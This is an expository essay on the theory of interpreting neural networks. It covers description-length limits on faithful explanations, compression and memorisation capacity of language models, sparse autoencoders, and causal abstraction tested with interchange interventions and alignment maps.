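In coding theory, the sender and receiver of a message also have to agree on a code beforehand, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* stresses that the length of a description depends on which code they choose. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures the length of an explanation in two parts. The first part describes the model's structure, and its length is the same for every reader. The second interprets what the components mean, and its length depends on the reader's frame of reference.

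Human readers already know a lot. If an AI names the capital of any country it is given, "it gives the country's capital" is a complete explanation for a reader who knows all the capitals, but other readers also need a list. A program that interpreted explanations as an educated person does would have to contain much of what that person knows, so it would be long and the bound would be correspondingly weak.

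Suzuki and Wang fix the interpreter before considering any AI, so c is the same for every AI and matters less as the environment becomes more complex. The theorem is therefore meaningful for sufficiently complex environments, but nobody has worked out how complex an environment must be before the bound exceeds what a human reader already knows.

### Adding internal states to the output

So far the theorem covers only behaviour. Suzuki and Wang remark that it can also cover internal states if these count as part of the output. An explanation is then completely faithful only if the interpreter can also recover every activation that the definition includes.

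This can raise the bound greatly. Suppose a model has 50 layers, each of which produces 5,000 numbers of 16 bits per token. Its activations take up 4 million bits per token, or 400 million bits for 100 tokens. Unless the activations can be described much more briefly given the input, an explanation that reproduces them all needs tens of millions of characters.

However, an account of the mechanism doesn't have to reproduce every activation, just as an account of how a calculator works doesn't have to give the voltage on every transistor. Someone who only wants to know whether a bank's network compares payments with income could add only the result of that comparison to the output. This might require a single extra number, and the bound would hardly change.

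A mechanism can have a short explanation even if the definition includes every activation. In the network with 1,000 identical units, one sentence about what each unit computes is enough to recover all their values.

The theorem also loses its connection with performance. An environment determines which answers are correct but not which activations are, so one has to use the AI's own activations as the standard. If the AI doesn't choose at random, its log-perplexity by that standard is zero, and the theorem only implies that an explanation must be about as long as the shortest description of whatever it reproduces. This is very close to the complexity gap theorem.

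A table of a network's activations for every input would be completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense, because it reproduces all the activations, but it would not show which activations cause which. Complete faithfulness in this sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a true account of how the network works.

### Explanations that are almost right

Suzuki and Wang consider only complete faithfulness and leave limits on less faithful explanations to future work. By their definition, an explanation is unfaithful if it gets even one probability wrong by one part in a million.

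*Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* studies certificates, which are sets of features whose values are enough to determine a model's prediction for an input. The paper notes that certificates with no errors are generally much longer than those that allow a few. For example, suppose a bank approves everyone who has a guarantor, unless more than 65 of 100 warning flags apply to them. If each flag applies to half of all applicants, independently of the others, then knowing that an applicant has a guarantor is enough to predict approval with an error rate of about one in 1,000. A certificate with no errors must also list at least 35 flags that don't apply to the applicant.

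Suzuki and Wang's inequality does limit one kind of inexact explanation. If a short explanation gives its own probabilities for the outputs, it defines a simple AI system, and the theorem applies to that system. Suppose the correct answers have a complexity of 1,660 bits, and the explanation has 100 characters, or 700 bits. Predictions made from the explanation alone will then have a log-perplexity of at least about 960 bits, ignoring the constant and the logarithmic term. A short explanation therefore can't predict complex answers with confidence. This limit has the same weaknesses as the original bound, including its dependence on what the interpreter knows.

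Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for an application, and that AI governance should assume explanations are "always incomplete" in their faithfulness. The first recommendation is sensible whether or not the bound is high. The second goes further than the theorem, which allows short, complete explanations when the environment is simple. An incomplete explanation, such as "the overdraft has a weight of zero", can also be exactly true of the part it covers.

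### Counting every part of an explanation

A short rule often depends on things that the person who states it forgets to count. The 2026 ICML paper *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* considers explanations that have to take inputs, produce outputs and be open to checking, all without access to the original model. It counts the size of the whole package that this requires. A bank's network that reads scanned application forms can illustrate the parts:

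| Part of the package | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Refuse when payments exceed 40% of income |
| Input adapter | Software that finds income and payments on the scanned form |
| Region selector | A test for whether the rule applies to this applicant |
| Corrections | A list of applicants about whom the rule is wrong |
| Decoder or output adapter | A conversion of the rule's result into the network's output format |
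| Certificate | Evidence that lets a reader check the package without the network |

The rule takes one line, but the adapter software that reads the form might be a large neural network. In the extreme case, someone could cheat by putting the whole original network into the adapter and offering the rule "report the adapter's output". Researchers who study mechanisms face the same danger with alignment maps, which match a network's internal states to the variables of a simpler model.

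The paper represents behaviour as a finite set of traces, which are input-output pairs. It proves that anyone can compile an exact package into a simulator, a program that reproduces those traces. In the bank example, the simulator would read the form with the adapter, use the selector to choose a rule, apply the rule, look for a correction, and convert the result. The simulator is longer than the package by at most a fixed amount of code, which connects the parts. The package therefore can't be much smaller than the shortest program that reproduces the traces.

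This argument resembles the proof of the complexity gap theorem but avoids one of the theorem's difficulties. The traces are finite and leave out inputs that never occur, so a network's erratic responses to those inputs can't add to the length.

The one-line rule is a good approximation of the network that applied the 40% rule with a million random exceptions, but an exact package must also contain a correction for every exception, which makes the full count much larger. In the paper's experiments on a variety of models, restoring the omitted parts also revealed large gaps between the apparent and actual size of explanations.

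Explaining only some inputs, or allowing errors, simplifies an explanation only if the omitted part is easy to describe. "For salaried applicants, the bank compares payments with income" is a real simplification because it is easy to tell who has a salary. A LIME explanation usually comes without a description of the region where it is accurate. If the boundary of that region is very irregular, describing it could take more bits than the weighted sum itself.

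In this theorem, as in the complexity gap theorem, the minimum size depends on the shortest program with the same behaviour, not on the size of the model. The theorem also doesn't require the package to match the model's mechanism. An exact package for the 1,000 past loan decisions could use the overdraft rule even though the network ignored overdrafts.

The paper recommends that researchers report "the whole ledger, not just the visible artifact". This is good advice for anyone who claims to have replaced a large model with a small explanation, but it is less relevant to researchers who don't want to replace the model.

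### Explanations read alongside the network

Neither theorem limits explanations that people use together with the network. Both theorems assume that the explanation is self-contained, so it must contain all the information needed to produce the outputs. A researcher who has the weights already has that information. The complexity of an output given both the input and the weights is at most a small constant, because a few lines of code can run the network. Replacing C(y|x) with this quantity in Suzuki and Wang's inequality removes the bound.

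Programmers use explanations of this kind all the time. A comment such as "this part sorts the customers by name" can be true of 200 lines of code without containing enough information to reproduce them. A reader who doubts the comment can examine the code or run it on a few lists.

The same approach would work for the model that memorised a million phone numbers. A researcher might say that the model finds the name in a stored list and copies out the number next to it. This account leaves the numbers in the network, so it can be a sentence long instead of 1,600 pages. The researcher can also test it by changing one stored number, which should change the model's answer about that person and nobody else. A phone book would predict the model's answers just as well, but not the result of this experiment.

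"Run the network and see" still doesn't count as an explanation, because the reader may use software only for steps they already understand. Looking up a number in a list is such a step, but performing a billion multiplications whose purpose nobody knows is not. An explanation can take details from the network, but it has to include the method itself.

Some people cannot use an explanation in this way because they have no access to the weights, such as a borrower who receives a letter from the bank or a customer of a company that keeps its model secret. They need a self-contained explanation, though usually of only one decision or one rule. An auditor with access to the weights could check a short claim about the mechanism for them, but they would then have to trust the auditor.

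## How far trained networks can be compressed

The theorems about short explanations matter only for models whose behaviour has no short description. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the most advanced models have no such description. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, while an explanation that people can work with is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is around a billion times smaller. They add that if so short an explanation existed, engineers could probably have made the model itself far smaller. An explanation that kept only the core features would lose the edge cases, which are unusual inputs that no simple rule handles correctly and often where the risks are.

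Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians in photographs, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

A paragraph is a strict limit, since people use manuals and reference books they could never memorize. But a 500-page manual contains only about 1.5 megabytes of text, and a terabyte would fill more than 600,000 such manuals. So the argument depends less on the exact limit than on how much of the terabyte the model's behaviour requires.

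### Parameters that only training needs

A short rule can exist and still be hard to find. Hinton's remark is good evidence that programmers could not easily write down rules for recognising pedestrians, but weaker evidence that nobody could extract such rules from a network that has already learned the task.

Networks also need more parameters for training than for running. In pruning, engineers set some of a trained network's weights to zero and keep them there. According to *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026), they can remove as much as half the parameters of a sufficiently large network, retrain it briefly, and match or improve on its original accuracy. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) says the extra parameters are useful at first because a larger network is more likely to contain a smaller one that trains well, and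 because they make a good solution easier to reach. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers.

Some pruning removes abilities rather than redundant parts. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned two mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative subnetworks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Removing half the experts made neither model detectably worse on the main test of writing code, and the damage was almost entirely to other abilities. Half the experts were therefore unnecessary for this one task, and an explanation of how the model writes code might be able to ignore them.

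Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that rounding the weights to 8 bits doesn't reduce the number of facts a model can store, but rounding them to 4 bits reduces it by about two-thirds. In distillation, engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. A perfect imitation would show that the large network had more parameters than its behaviour required, but a small network that only matched its accuracy would not.

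Removing half the weights and storing the rest in 8 bits instead of 16 would shrink a terabyte to 250 gigabytes. These methods show that a useful model can be much larger than necessary. But they reduce its size by a factor of four, not a billion, and the smaller network is no easier to read.

Far greater compression is possible if running time doesn't matter. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network is large, but the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are simple to describe. A short program could contain both, along with the random-number generator's starting number, and recreate the network by repeating the training.

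AlphaZero's behaviour therefore has a low Kolmogorov complexity, and premise 3, taken literally, is false of it. But reading the program would not help anyone understand AlphaZero's play, and anyone who wanted to use the program to predict AlphaZero's next move would first have to repeat the training. The trained network saves that work, so a model can be worth having even if it has a short description.

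Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of information that accounts for limited computing power. Among the models that run within a time limit, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, and count the information in that model. Premise 3 would be more plausible with a similar limit: what capable models do has no short description that people could use in a reasonable time.

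### What exceptions cost

The minimum description length principle makes it possible to keep every edge case and still have a compact explanation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits it to Jorma Rissanen, who introduced it in 1978. The principle is to choose the rule that gives the shortest total description of the data:

L(data) = L(rule) + L(data given rule)

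L(rule) is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and L(data given rule) is the number needed to correct the rule's mistakes.

Suppose a network answers yes or no in 10,000 cases, and a rule predicts 9,900 of the answers. A full table of the answers takes 10,000 bits. Identifying one case out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so listing the 100 exceptions takes about 1,330. Their order doesn't matter, and a code that ignores it saves about 525 bits, leaving roughly 800. If the rule takes 200 bits, the whole explanation takes about 1,000 bits, about a tenth of the table, and reproduces every answer.

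| Cases the rule gets right | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 110 |
| 99% | 800 |
| 90% | 4,700 |
| 75% | 8,100 |
| 50% | 10,000 |

If the exceptions have something in common, extending the rule to cover them may take fewer bits than listing them. For example, a 100-bit clause about self-employed applicants that accounts for 50 of the 100 exceptions would shorten the list from 800 bits to 450, making the total description 250 bits shorter.

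*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* applies the same formula to explanations of networks. The first term then measures the explanation's complexity, and the second measures its error. The paper sets a limit on the error and looks for the simplest explanation within it, rather than minimising the sum. This is sensible when safety is at stake, because the sum grows by about eight bits for each of the 100 exceptions, whether the mistake is harmless or disastrous.

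Compression can therefore keep the edge cases, but somebody has to find them first. A bank can check 10,000 applications, but nobody can try every prompt that a language model might receive. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that explaining things encourages learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. This is a good reason to keep testing a model after finding a rule that seems to explain it, but it isn't evidence that the exceptions are too numerous to list.

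### How precisely the weights must be stored

Another way to measure a network's complexity is to ask how precisely its weights must be stored. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different settings of the parameters work equally well, relates this to the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the loss may exceed its minimum by a small amount ε, specifying the weights takes about

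λ × log₂(1/ε) bits,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. It measures how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter.

Suppose a model has two weights and the tolerance is 1/1,024. If the loss is the sum of the squares of the weights, each weight must be within about 1/32 of its best value. Specifying the weights that precisely takes 5 bits each, or 10 in total, so λ is 1. If the loss depends only on the first weight, the second can have any value, so 5 bits are enough and λ is ½. In simple statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be much lower.

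Urdshals, Lau and colleagues tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), using Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. For a large part of training, the number of values a model needed increased linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Both rose as training continued, so the models became harder to compress as they learned more.

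This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, because it links learning to complexity in real language models. But the test allowed a lot of error. In the usual units, a rise of 0.5 in the loss raises the model's perplexity by about 65%. Urdshals and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates of λ may be far from the true values.

### How much a language model can store

Much of what a language model learns consists of facts, and researchers can measure how many facts fit into its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of imaginary people, choosing each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, which let them calculate how many bits of information a model had learned. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

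In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random sequences of tokens instead of biographies and estimated the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 increased the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter on average, so most of the extra bits held no data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a test with random labels.

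For a model with 8 billion parameters, these estimates imply the following capacities, assuming one byte per character and 3,000 characters per page:

| Bits per parameter | Total storage | Equivalent in printed pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 gigabytes | 270,000 |
| 2 | 2 gigabytes | 670,000 |
| 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes | 1.2 million |

Even the lowest estimate of capacity is far more information than any book contains. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined. If a model has filled this capacity with facts that follow no pattern, premise 3 is true of it for practical purposes. The random data in the experiments had a short description, because a computer generated it from a starting number, but real people's birthdays have no such generator.

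However, these figures are capacities, so they don't show what a model trained on ordinary text has stored. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, the models memorised less about particular passages and relied more on general patterns. Some of those patterns might have short descriptions, but we can't tell from a model's capacity how much of it the patterns take up.

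### Explaining how a model looks up facts

An explanation that people use together with the network can leave the facts in the network and describe only how it looks them up, as with the model that memorised a million phone numbers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a lookup method could be, with a recipe for building a network layer that can store any list of facts. Each fact links a key, such as "capital of France", to a value, such as "Paris", and both are represented by lists of numbers.

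When the layer receives a query, it works roughly as follows:

1. It compares the query with every stored key and squares each similarity.
2. It multiplies each value by the result for its key and adds everything up.
3. The model then chooses the possible answer that best matches the total.

If each key consists of 1,000 random numbers, the correct value gets a weight of about 1, and the others get about 0.001 each. The unwanted contributions mostly cancel out unless the layer holds too many facts. The number of facts that fit grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, and Garcia and colleagues prove that no design can exceed this rate. The method can be described just as briefly however many facts the layer stores.

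Garcia and colleagues designed this layer, so trained models may not look facts up in the same way. They also prove that almost any layer of this kind can be rewritten as a memory that compares queries with stored examples. But that includes layers that do arithmetic, so we can't use the result to tell which layers are for storing facts.

The layer is also less convenient than a phone book, because the facts share the same parameters. Researchers can still test their understanding of the layer by changing some of the facts. Garcia and colleagues replaced the layer with one they built from a revised list of facts. The model then gave the new answers for the changed facts and almost always kept its old answers for the others.

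Whether an explanation needs to list everything the model has stored depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how the model finds a capital city needs only a description of the method, and can ask the model for any particular capital. But a company that wants to know whether its model has memorised any customer's address would have to search everything the model has stored, though a description of the method might help with the search.

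### Removing facts while keeping procedures

If facts take up much of a model, compressing it might remove facts before it removes reasoning, contrary to premise 4. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence for this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They divided weight matrices in three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model into components, estimated how sharply changing each component would raise the model's average loss, and removed the components with the smallest effect. A component that helps the model recite one passage has little effect on average loss because the model rarely uses it.

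| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a text supplied with the question | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

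Arithmetic is harder to classify. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised individual sums, or that exact calculation may depend on components with few other uses. If the second explanation is right, the edit damaged a real procedure, so removing rarely used components can sometimes impair reasoning.

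The experiment shows that a model can lose most of its ability to recite text and still do about as well on logic problems. The gigabytes that a model needs for memorised text therefore don't measure how long an explanation of its reasoning must be. But the experiment changed the model without explaining it, and the reasoning that survived could still be very complicated.

### Scoring explanations by their length

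Description length can also be used to compare methods of interpreting a network. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use it to score sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something that people can recognise. To describe the activations for one token, it is enough to list the active features and their strengths, which takes at most about

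(number of active features) × (bits per strength + log₂ of the dictionary size).

For one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a typical autoencoder used 65 features per token from a dictionary of 25,000. Identifying each feature takes about 14.6 bits and recording its strength takes 7, for a total of 65 × (14.6 + 7), or about 1,405 bits per token. Listing the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

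At the other extreme, the dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that each text would activate only one feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,000 bits, which is still more than the ordinary autoencoder needs.

As Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, the comparison with the 5,376 bits is not entirely fair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in the activations. Minimum description length would also count the bits needed to correct the rest. If the remaining 7% resembles random noise spread evenly over the 768 activations, correcting it takes roughly 3,900 bits. The total is then about 5,300 bits, which is hardly a saving. The autoencoder gives a much shorter description only if the remainder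 doesn't matter, which we can't determine by counting bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that reproduced the images equally well. Autoencoders with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while those with very few learned something close to whole digits from the training images. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could form part of several different digits. In this simple case, the shortest description was also the most natural one for people. But they don't think a short description is enough. They also require that a reader can understand each feature separately, without considering how it combines with all the others.

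*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises the question of what kind of description should be short. It divides the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. The method aims for pieces of which the model needs only a small fraction for any one input. To check that the other pieces are unnecessary, it searches for the combination of removals that would do the most damage.

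A description of all the pieces may be no shorter than the network, because there can be more pieces than the weight matrices have rows or columns. But explaining why the model produced a particular word requires studying only the pieces it used for that word. Premise 3 could therefore be true of the whole model even if each output has a fairly short explanation.

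## Causal abstraction: when a simpler account is true of the mechanism

Premise 4 is that shortening an explanation removes the reasoning itself, not incidental detail. To test it, we need to define when an account that leaves things out is still true of a network's mechanism. Researchers who study causal abstraction define this by making matching changes inside the network and inside a simpler procedure, then checking whether the outputs still match.

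### Two accounts of a network that adds

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the account as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. In a network, the variables are the inputs, units and outputs, and the weights determine the mechanisms. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its mechanism, and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged.

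Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, using three hidden units, which are units between the input and the output:

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = c, h₃ = a − b, output = h₁ + h₂

For the input 1, 2, 3, the hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 3, 3 and −1, and the output is 6. Intervening to set h₁ to 9 changes the output to 12. Setting h₃ to 9 doesn't affect the output, because the output doesn't depend on h₃.

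One explanation of the network is that it adds a and b, then adds c. Another is that it adds b and c, then adds a. Both give the right output for all 1,000 possible inputs, so nobody can tell from the network's behaviour which is true of its mechanism.

### Aligning an account with a network

To test an account, we have to specify which parts of the network it describes. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern made this precise in 2019 with constructive abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues generalise. An alignment assigns each variable in the account a group of units that stands for it. The groups can't overlap, and the account leaves out any units that aren't in a group. The alignment also includes a function for each group that translates the units' values into a value of the corresponding variable.

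Together, these functions form an abstraction map τ, which translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the account. They also determine a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the account. The account is a constructive abstraction of the network if

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the account under ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a translation. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the change and then making it in the account.

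Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every alignment amounts to dropping variables, then merging variables, then merging values. For example, describing a pocket calculator as adding column by column drops the circuit that lights the display, merges several wires into one digit, and merges all voltages above a threshold into the single value "on". The equation determines whether such a description simplifies too much.

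### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers usually test an alignment with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of its internal values with the values it computes on another input, the source. They then make the corresponding replacement in the account and compare the outputs.

Suppose the base input is a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and the source input is a = 4, b = 5, c = 7. In the a+b account, h₁ stands for the sum of a and b. Replacing h₁ with its value from the source changes it from 3 to 9. The network then adds h₂, which is still 3, and outputs 12. Making the same replacement in the account also gives 9 + 3 = 12. The two always agree, because both add the source's a and b to the base's c.

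In the b+c account, let h₂ stand for b + c. After the swap, the network adds the base's h₁ (3) to the source's h₂ (7), which gives 10. The account adds the base's a (1) to the source's b + c (12), which gives 13. No other choice of units makes this account pass every swap.

| Account | Unit that stands for the first sum | Network after the swap | Account after the swap | Share of all swaps that match |
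|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a and b, then c | h₁ | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Add b and c, then a | h₂ | 10 | 13 | 10% |

The last column is the interchange intervention accuracy. The b+c account scores 10% because it matches only when the base and the source happen to have the same b.

The a+b account omits h₃ but contains nothing false. An account can therefore leave out part of a network and still include all of the network's reasoning, so premise 4 is not true of networks in general. Whether it is true of a particular network depends on what that network does with the omitted parts.

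Interchange interventions can also show that an account merges too many values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. One unit computes how far the first number exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't. Another does the same with the numbers reversed, and a third adds the two numbers. The output is half the sum of the three units' values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues simplify this to "check which number is larger, then output it", and present the result as a constructive abstraction.

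However, it fails their own definition. Suppose the base is 1, 2 and the source is 9, 1. Taking the first two units from the source gives 8 and 0, the base's sum is 3, and the network outputs 5.5. In the account, the swap changes the result of the check to "the first number is larger", so the output should be the base's first number, 1. A true account is that the network adds the gap between the two numbers to their sum and halves the result, without ever choosing between them. This account is just as short, and it includes the size of the gap, which affects the output.

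### When the omitted part matters a little

Real networks may have few units that do nothing at all. Suppose the adding network also adds 0.09 × h₃ to its output and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. For the input 9, 1, 3, h₃ is 8, so the network adds 0.72 to the correct sum of 13 and outputs 14.

The a+b account now fails some interchange interventions. If the base is 9, 1, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 7, the network gives 13 and the account gives 12. The two outputs match whenever the base's a and b differ by five or less. This holds for 80 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 80%.

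Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' general definition of approximate abstraction leaves three choices open: how to measure the distance between two outcomes, how likely each intervention is, and whether to report the average distance, the largest, or another statistic. These choices matter even in this tiny network. The a+b account is wrong after 20% of swaps, but never by more than 1. If a and b never differed by more than 5 in practice, the a+b account would always be right.

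A slightly longer account is exact: add a and b, then add c, then add 1 if a exceeds b by six or more, or subtract 1 if b exceeds a by six or more. This merges the 19 possible values of h₃ into three. The shorter account scored 80% because it left out a small step that was easy to state, not because the network's reasoning was beyond description.

### Variables that several units share

In trained networks, a single unit often helps represent several variables, so the variables don't each have their own group of units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. The two inputs form a point on a plane, which the network's weights rotate by 20 degrees to give the values of two units. The network answers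 "true" if those values add up to more than 1.8.

An intervention on the first unit counts against the obvious account, that the network stores the two inputs and checks whether both are 1. For the base input 0, 1, the units are about −0.34 and 0.94, and for the source input 1, 1, they are about 0.60 and 1.28. If the first unit stood for the first input, replacing its base value with its source value should make the answer "true", but the units then total only 1.54, and the network answers "false".

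Rotating the plane back by 20 degrees separates the inputs again. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate in the rotated plane and then undoes the rotation, the result is 0.60 and 1.28, so the network outputs "true", as the account requires. The account was already true of the network, but the researcher had been testing it along the wrong axes.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. It involves the following steps:

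1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the activations of one layer.
2. Replace some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Undo the rotation and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the account's output after the matching swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.

Training changes only the rotation, not the network's weights. The rotation is an alignment map, a reversible function that recodes the network's internal states so that separate coordinates can stand for separate variables.

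Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a network they had trained to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, a pair of identical shapes matches another identical pair but not a pair of different shapes. The account is that the network checks whether the first two objects are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and compares the results. The search found a rotation with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. This is evidence that premise 4 can fail for a trained network as well as a hand-built one.

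Geiger, Wu and colleagues also reached 100% with a language model that judged whether one sentence implied another, when the sentences differed in a single word. One variable in the account recorded whether the first word implied the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split the part of the network that stood for this variable into one part for each word. The network was storing the two words there and had not yet computed the relation between them. They could not split the relation this way in the network that compared pairs of objects. A perfect score therefore may not show whether the network has already performed the step that the account describes.

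Searching only for rotations makes sense if the linear representation hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, networks encode information in linear subspaces, so a variable corresponds to one or more directions in activation space. A direction is a weighted sum of units, such as h₁ + h₂. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list studies that found variables in this form for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. But they also cite small networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store each symbol's position in the size of the activations, not in their direction. They knew of no large pretrained language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly.

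### Why unrestricted maps fit every account

The definition of causal abstraction does not require alignment maps to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if an alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
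2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different internal states.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable but not universal. For instance, a network can lose information when it replaces negative numbers with zero. They prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the usual design for language models) almost surely lose no information when their weights are random.

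The original adding network, without the extra 0.09 × h₃, satisfies all five assumptions, so the theorem also covers the b+c account, which failed when h₂ stood for b + c. The proof works by building a suitable map. For this network, the construction is as follows:

1. The 1,000 inputs produce 1,000 different states of the three units. Recode each state as three new coordinates, choosing them so that each coordinate on its own is enough to identify the input.
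2. Let one coordinate stand for b + c. This is possible because anyone who knows the input can work out b + c.
3. An interchange intervention combines this coordinate from the source with the other two from the base. If the inputs differ, the combination never occurs naturally. There are 999,000 such combinations.
4. The map must turn each combination back into a state of h₁, h₂ and h₃, but nothing so far determines which state. Choose one that makes the network give the output that the account requires.

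For the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 7, the account requires 13, so the map could set both h₁ and h₂ to 6.5, which the network adds to get 13. Infinitely many states lead to each output, so every combination can have its own state, which keeps the map reversible.

The b+c account now passes every test, but only because whoever built the map worked out the answers in advance. The theorem therefore raises the worry that an account can pass even when it has nothing to do with the network's reasoning. This doesn't support premise 4, because it doesn't show that simple accounts omit the real reasoning.

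### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained both linear maps, which were essentially rotations, and non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks of various sizes.

The first experiment used a multilayer perceptron that compared pairs of objects. With linear maps, the accuracy of the account with two separate equality checks fell substantially in the third layer. This would normally suggest that the network no longer kept the results of the checks there in a usable form. With powerful non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even when the network's weights were random, the most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy.

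They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". In the account, a single variable records whether the giver was named first or second, and the model then outputs the other name.

| Language models | Could they do the task? | Accuracy of the account |
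|---|---|---|
| All sizes, random weights | No | 100% with a non-linear map |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, fully trained | No | Lower than with random weights, with a non-linear map |
| 410 million parameters, throughout training | Only from about step 3,000 | Nearly 100% with the largest non-linear map |
| 410 million parameters, fully trained | Yes | Nearly 100% with a linear map |

The models with random weights violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Since they had learned nothing about names or sentences, the method that the account described must have come from the map.

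One account says that the perceptron copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, including non-linear ones. Further experiments suggested that the information about the first object was present but the maps were too weak to use it, so this failure is not good evidence against the account.

By contrast, as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found this suggestive but could not give a formal reason why it should favour linear maps. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

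### Why linear maps are not a complete remedy

The most direct reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, which can't store 999,000 answers. But the adding network shows that a rotation can still make a false account pass.

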